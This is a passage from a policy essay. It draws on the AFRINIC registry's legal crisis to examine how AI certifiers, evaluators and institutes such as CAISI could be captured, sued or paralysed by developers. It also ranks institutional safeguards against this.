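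Until then, companies have more reason to influence the rules than to sue over them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. Under the bill, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. Catastrophic means 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that this leaves out the more common harms.

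In August 2026 the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of new models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it and that smaller labs were unhappy. Without publication, outsiders can't check whether the thresholds favour the companies that helped set them. The companies' involvement does not prove capture, because a government has to consult companies about a voluntary scheme.

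### The home court

Private certifiers, the Partnership on AI and a non-profit chip registry would all be subject to the courts of the country where they were incorporated, as AFRINIC is. A government institute is better protected because the treasury pays its staff and nobody can petition to dissolve it as an insolvent company, though a court can still review its decisions.

CAISI is also hard to sue because it has few powers. According to The Next Web, it can't demand documents or stop a release, and a company can legally refuse an evaluation and release its model anyway. The White House framework expressly imposes no licensing requirement, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. An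 evaluator can evidently do useful work without legal powers, though companies are most likely to refuse evaluation when they have the most to hide.

Ministers are a greater threat than courts to an institute of this kind. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says that CAISI's director, Collin Burns, was reportedly pushed out after four days. Burns had worked for Anthropic, so there may have been a legitimate concern about a conflict of interest. But four days is very short compared with the year of litigation it took before AFRINIC's board lost its quorum.

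The draft federal bill would make private auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, except, as Kalkar and colleagues note, in cases of wilful misconduct. The summary of the bill does not mention lawsuits by developers that fail an audit, which would be the closest equivalent to Cloud Innovation's. Many observers expected the bill to fail, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

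### When the regulated choose the regulator

AFRINIC's address holders elect most of the board that decides whether those holders have followed the rules. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies have similar control over it, and so would the members of an industry-run chip registry. A private certifier's customers can influence it without a vote, by choosing which certifier to pay.

Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first didn't give them a top rating. The agencies therefore had a reason to be lenient, and investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent evaluation and to either Humane Intelligence or Civitaas Insights, so they have a professional interest in the subject, but the credit-rating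 precedent is strong.

AI evaluators also depend on developers for access. Developers largely decide what evaluators test, how long they have and what they may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor might believe its future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding, even if nobody has said so. Many of the experts also own shares in the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions soon arose over publishing the findings.

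*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on the other services an auditor can sell to a client. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and stop developers from choosing their evaluators. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. The fee would closely resemble the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of American public companies.

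A trust is a weaker alternative. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board for six years. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. The trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement. This protects individual members from Meta, but the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust.

AFRINIC's experience suggests that independent funding alone does not protect an institution from capture. Its members had to pay to keep their addresses, and it usually had a surplus, but those members also chose its board. An AI certifier would need a board that the companies it certifies do not choose, as well as independent funding.

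Checks on voters matter most in an organisation with many small members. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum would find it hard to impersonate one another. A registry with thousands of members that make AI agents would be much more exposed to vote manipulation, especially if a company could cheaply create affiliates and sign each one up. It would need rules like those of September 2025, under which AFRINIC stopped accepting votes by power of attorney and told all of a member's contacts who would vote on its behalf.

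### Vacant seats

AFRINIC couldn't replace its directors because too few remained to form a quorum. Company law elsewhere can prevent this. In California, for example, the remaining directors of a non-profit can ordinarily fill vacant seats even without a quorum. An AI certifier incorporated there could therefore replace its missing directors, unless its bylaws prevented this.

A treaty organisation can also stop working because its posts are left unfilled. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and every state in the organisation must agree to each appointment. The United States blocked new appointments, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. Immunity from suit did not prevent this, because the United States did not need a court order to block appointments. If an AI inspectorate required unanimous agreement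 on its judges or inspectors, any member state could disable it in the same way.

The UN's AI panel is safer in this respect. It has 40 members, so a few vacancies would matter little, and the General Assembly can vote in replacements. A government can usually replace the head of its institute quickly too, as when Chris Fall became director of CAISI soon after Burns left. But the same power makes it easy for a minister to dismiss a director.

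### Finding a substitute

Each region has only one address registry, and during AFRINIC's crisis nobody had authority to take over its work. Private AI certifiers needn't have this problem. Connecticut can approve up to five, so if a court order stopped one from operating, developers could go to another. But a developer might also switch certifiers after an unwelcome finding, as banks did with credit rating agencies. A law could require that the new certifier be given the old one's file, including any negative findings.

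Restoring a stalled institution quickly would matter more for an AI certifier than it did for AFRINIC. AFRINIC's existing records stayed useful through three years without a board because most address holders didn't change. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a certificate should cover only a particular version of a system in a particular use, and that each significant update needs another review. Under that rule, if a certifier stopped work for six months, many of its certificates could end up covering versions no longer in use.

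The handover would also be harder for a certifier than for a registry, which can keep a copy of its database abroad and whose data are mostly public. A certifier holds trade secrets and may test models whose safeguards the developer has weakened or removed, as CAISI often does. No developer would want an unfamiliar organization to receive this material in an emergency, so the licensing authority would have to choose the substitute and check its security well before anyone needed it.

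A chip registry would be more like AFRINIC, since governments would presumably want one complete list. Keeping an up-to-date copy with another agency would preserve much of the registry's value. Government institutes fall between these cases. If a court stopped one from working, another could continue testing, but only if the developer gave it access.

### Legal pressure on participants

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised its plan to become a for-profit company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop the plan.

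*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee and less than $75,000 in annual income, for the names of its donors, when and how much each gave, and its communications about OpenAI's governance. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, avoided handing over everything, but when he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

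Encode, a policy group with three employees, had worked on SB 53, a California AI safety law. OpenAI asked for Encode's documents and communications about that law too. Free legal help saved the group thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said the company was not suing Encode and had only commented on SB 53, not opposed it. This is a reasonable explanation for the questions about Musk's money, but a much weaker one for the questions about state legislation. The judge seemed to have doubts too, and said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering its permission for this line of inquiry after seeing how much OpenAI wanted.

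The recipients still had to find lawyers before a court could help them. The letters that Cloud Innovation sent to people who had shared an article probably worked in a similar way, since giving in costs less than winning in court. An AI body's legal form does little to protect people like these. UN immunity would probably protect the AI panel's members in their official work, but not a small charity that sent the panel evidence about a company. Institutions that rely on public commenters or civil society members would have to protect them separately, for example by paying for their legal defence.

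### A refused certificate

Suppose a law requires frontier models to be certified before they are sold, which no American law yet does, and one of the certifiers is a non-profit in California. The non-profit spends $40 million a year, its member companies elect its board, and its bylaws resemble AFRINIC's. It refuses to certify a new model because the model gives too much help with making biological weapons. The developer expects $3 billion in profit from the model and sues in a California court.

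A lawsuit that raises the developer's chance of getting the certificate by ten percentage points is worth up to $300 million to the developer, or seven and a half times the certifier's annual budget. For Cloud Innovation, the same improvement was worth about one year of AFRINIC's budget, based on the price of large address blocks.

The table follows the dispute through the stages of AFRINIC's crisis.

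| Stage | The developer's move | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Disputes the test results | A second panel of experts reviews them by a fixed date |
| Interim order | Asks the court to let it sell the model until trial | The certifier decides before release, so no customer yet depends on the model |
| Frozen accounts | Claims lost profits and asks to attach the certifier's money | A separate trust holds a year's running costs |
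| Loss of the board | An allied member challenges directors or the election | Remaining directors can fill seats, and staff verify voters |
| Nobody to instruct lawyers | Continues its cases after the chief executive leaves | The bylaws name a deputy |
| Receivership | Asks for a receiver | The order is narrow and expires after an election |
| Winding-up | Petitions to dissolve the certifier | The licensing authority transfers its files to another certifier |

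The outcome would probably depend on the interim order. Cloud Innovation already had its addresses, so a judge could preserve the existing situation by ordering AFRINIC to do nothing. The developer has no certificate, so it would need a court to order that one be issued or to suspend the law, and courts are much more reluctant to give a claimant before trial what it hopes to win at the end.

This advantage disappears if the certifier approves a model and later wants to withdraw the certificate. By then the developer would have customers, and it could argue, as Cloud Innovation did, that losing them would cause irreversible harm. Certificates that expire after a year would help somewhat, because the developer would have to apply again, but a court can also forbid the certifier from refusing to renew. A judge in Seychelles, Cloud Innovation's home country, did this to AFRINIC in 2021, though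 the court voided the order the next year.

Freezing the certifier's money would also be harder in California than it was in Mauritius. California generally allows a claimant to attach a defendant's money before judgment only for a contract claim whose amount is fixed or easy to calculate, and lost profits on an unreleased model are neither fixed nor easy to calculate. A trust would still be useful, because lawyers' fees could use up the certifier's money even without a freeze.

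AFRINIC's board still needed its receiver's consent for its decisions in September 2026, a year after the election, according to *Afrinic SAGA* (2026), published by Lu Heng's outlet BTW Media. If the dispute did reach receivership, a receiver with that power over a certifier could approve the disputed model. The court's order should therefore leave certificates to the technical staff or to another certifier.

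A second panel could settle many cases before any of this happened. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators who took no part in the original test review disputed findings, funded by a reserve that neither the companies nor the first evaluator can block. They also propose an arbitrator to make final decisions in disputes about access to information. Neither the panel nor the arbitrator would stop a petition to dissolve the certifier, because such a petition depends on company law and not on the test.

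### Why AI developers differ from network operators

Network operators all need one accurate register of who holds which addresses. This includes Cloud Innovation, whose addresses would be worth little if networks stopped trusting the register. When the company petitioned to dissolve AFRINIC, it also asked for a successor. The two sides disputed who controls the register and what power comes with it, but both had reasons to keep the register working.

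An AI developer may have no such reason, because if its certifier collapsed and the law then let it sell its models without a certificate, it would save money and time. Unlike AFRINIC's staff, the certifier's staff couldn't rely on the industry's goodwill through three years without a board. A developer might also lobby to repeal the law, or launch its model in another country first.

If the law allows a model's release when its certifier can't decide, a developer gains by paralysing the certifier. If the law forbids release, paralysis hurts the developer too, and it would do better to seek a friendlier certifier. Forbidding release protects better against sabotage, but it would also block honest developers whenever a certifier failed for some other reason, so this rule needs a substitute certifier that can start work quickly.

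Some developers may want a regulator, because a certificate can reassure customers and a large company can afford tests that a small competitor can't. Capture might then produce rules that are too strict for newcomers. The danger at AFRINIC was almost the reverse, since a large address holder wanted looser rules.

IP addresses are also scarce, so AFRINIC could give a block to one member only by withholding it from others. An AI certifier can approve every model that passes, so developers have less reason to fight one another over its decisions, though each still has a great deal to gain from the decision on its own model.

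States are likely to interfere more with AI than they have with Internet addresses, because advanced models matter to their armies and intelligence services. The records of one registry's collapse provide very little evidence of how an AI institution would cope with that kind of pressure.

### What immunity costs

Immunity from suit would have protected AFRINIC from the lawsuits that froze its accounts and blocked its elections. The UN has such immunity, but Haiti's cholera epidemic shows that it can leave people the UN harms without a remedy. In October 2010 sewage from a UN peacekeepers' camp contaminated a river and caused an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN's treaty obliges it to offer another way to settle private claims, but it rejected the victims' claims in 2013 and never set up the claims commission that its agreement with Haiti provided for. Victims sued in New York,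 where an appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. The UN apologised that December and asked governments for $400 million to help Haiti, but they gave only a small part of it.

A developer that wrongly lost its licence would suffer far less than the victims in Haiti did, but it might be in much the same legal position. So might people harmed by a model that an inspectorate with legal immunity had carelessly approved. The Haiti case also shows that a treaty body can do little when its member states decline to pay.

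A state can exert the same pressure on purpose. The United States, long the largest funder of the World Health Organization (WHO), announced in January 2025 that it would leave, and the WHO had to cut its budget and staff. Immunity also does not prevent companies from influencing an institution. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic as an example of capture.

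Lawsuits can also correct a private body that has gone wrong. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes safety codes. In 1971 an official of a company that made boiler safety devices used his position on one of the society's committees to help produce a letter suggesting that a competitor's product was unsafe. The competitor, Hydrolevel, lost sales and sued. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the society was liable under competition law, although it was a non-profit and its volunteers hadn't acted for its benefit. If the society had been immune, Hydrolevel would have had no claim against it.

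AFRINIC also gave the courts some reason to intervene. A judge found that it had deliberately flouted an order, and a court eventually made it hold an election.

Narrower protection would therefore be better than full immunity for most AI bodies. A law could require a judge to hear both sides before freezing a certifier's money or stopping its elections, and could protect findings made in good faith. Developers and injured members of the public could still sue over fraud, bias or a refusal to follow the published procedure. A treaty inspectorate would probably need broader immunity, because no state would accept another state's courts as its supervisor. In that case, it should have its own independent tribunal, with money set aside for compensation.

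### The safeguards, ranked by evidence

The evidence for any of these safeguards comes from few cases. The ranking below puts direct comparisons ahead of single examples.

| Rank | Safeguard | Evidence | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified voters and no powers of attorney | Two elections at AFRINIC in 2025, less than three months apart, of which only the second produced a board | Member-run non-profits and registries |
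| 2 | Checks before approval | ARIN refused Lu's request in 2013, while AFRINIC tried to take addresses back years later | Certifiers, inspectorates |
| 3 | Staff who can continue without a board | AFRINIC's register stayed online for three years | Registries, much less for certifiers |
| 4 | Binding arbitration | ARIN's dispute with Micfo ended in about four months, but the fraud was easy to prove | Private bodies with contracts |
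| 5 | A receiver with narrow powers | AFRINIC got a board without a forced settlement, but it took two years | Private bodies |

Verified voting comes first because the same registry held both elections with almost the same members. AFRINIC also changed other things between them, including the nomination committee, so the new voting rules may not be the only reason the second election went better. The evidence for checks before approval is less direct because ARIN and AFRINIC differed in many ways, but courts are reluctant to grant a new benefit before trial, which is another reason to expect these checks to work. They would also help more kinds of AI institutions than verified voting would.

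Several other safeguards have not been tested in an AI institution or in a registry under attack. The most promising is a rule that lets the remaining directors fill vacant seats, together with a named deputy who can instruct lawyers. It costs almost nothing and is already ordinary law in some places. A common fund that assigns evaluators has a good precedent in the oversight of financial audits, and the failure of credit ratings is strong evidence that the problem it addresses is real. But nobody has shown that an administrator could find enough qualified AI evaluators without ties to the developers.

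There is less evidence that a substitute operator would work. The registries' draft rules provide for one, but no registry has used it, and taking over from an AI certifier would be harder because of the secret material it holds. A trust that holds a certifier's reserves might keep them available if the certifier's accounts were frozen, though a claimant could try to attach that money too. Legal protection for findings made in good faith is the hardest safeguard to judge, because it would stop some justified lawsuits along with some abusive ones, and no AI certifier has yet faced either kind.
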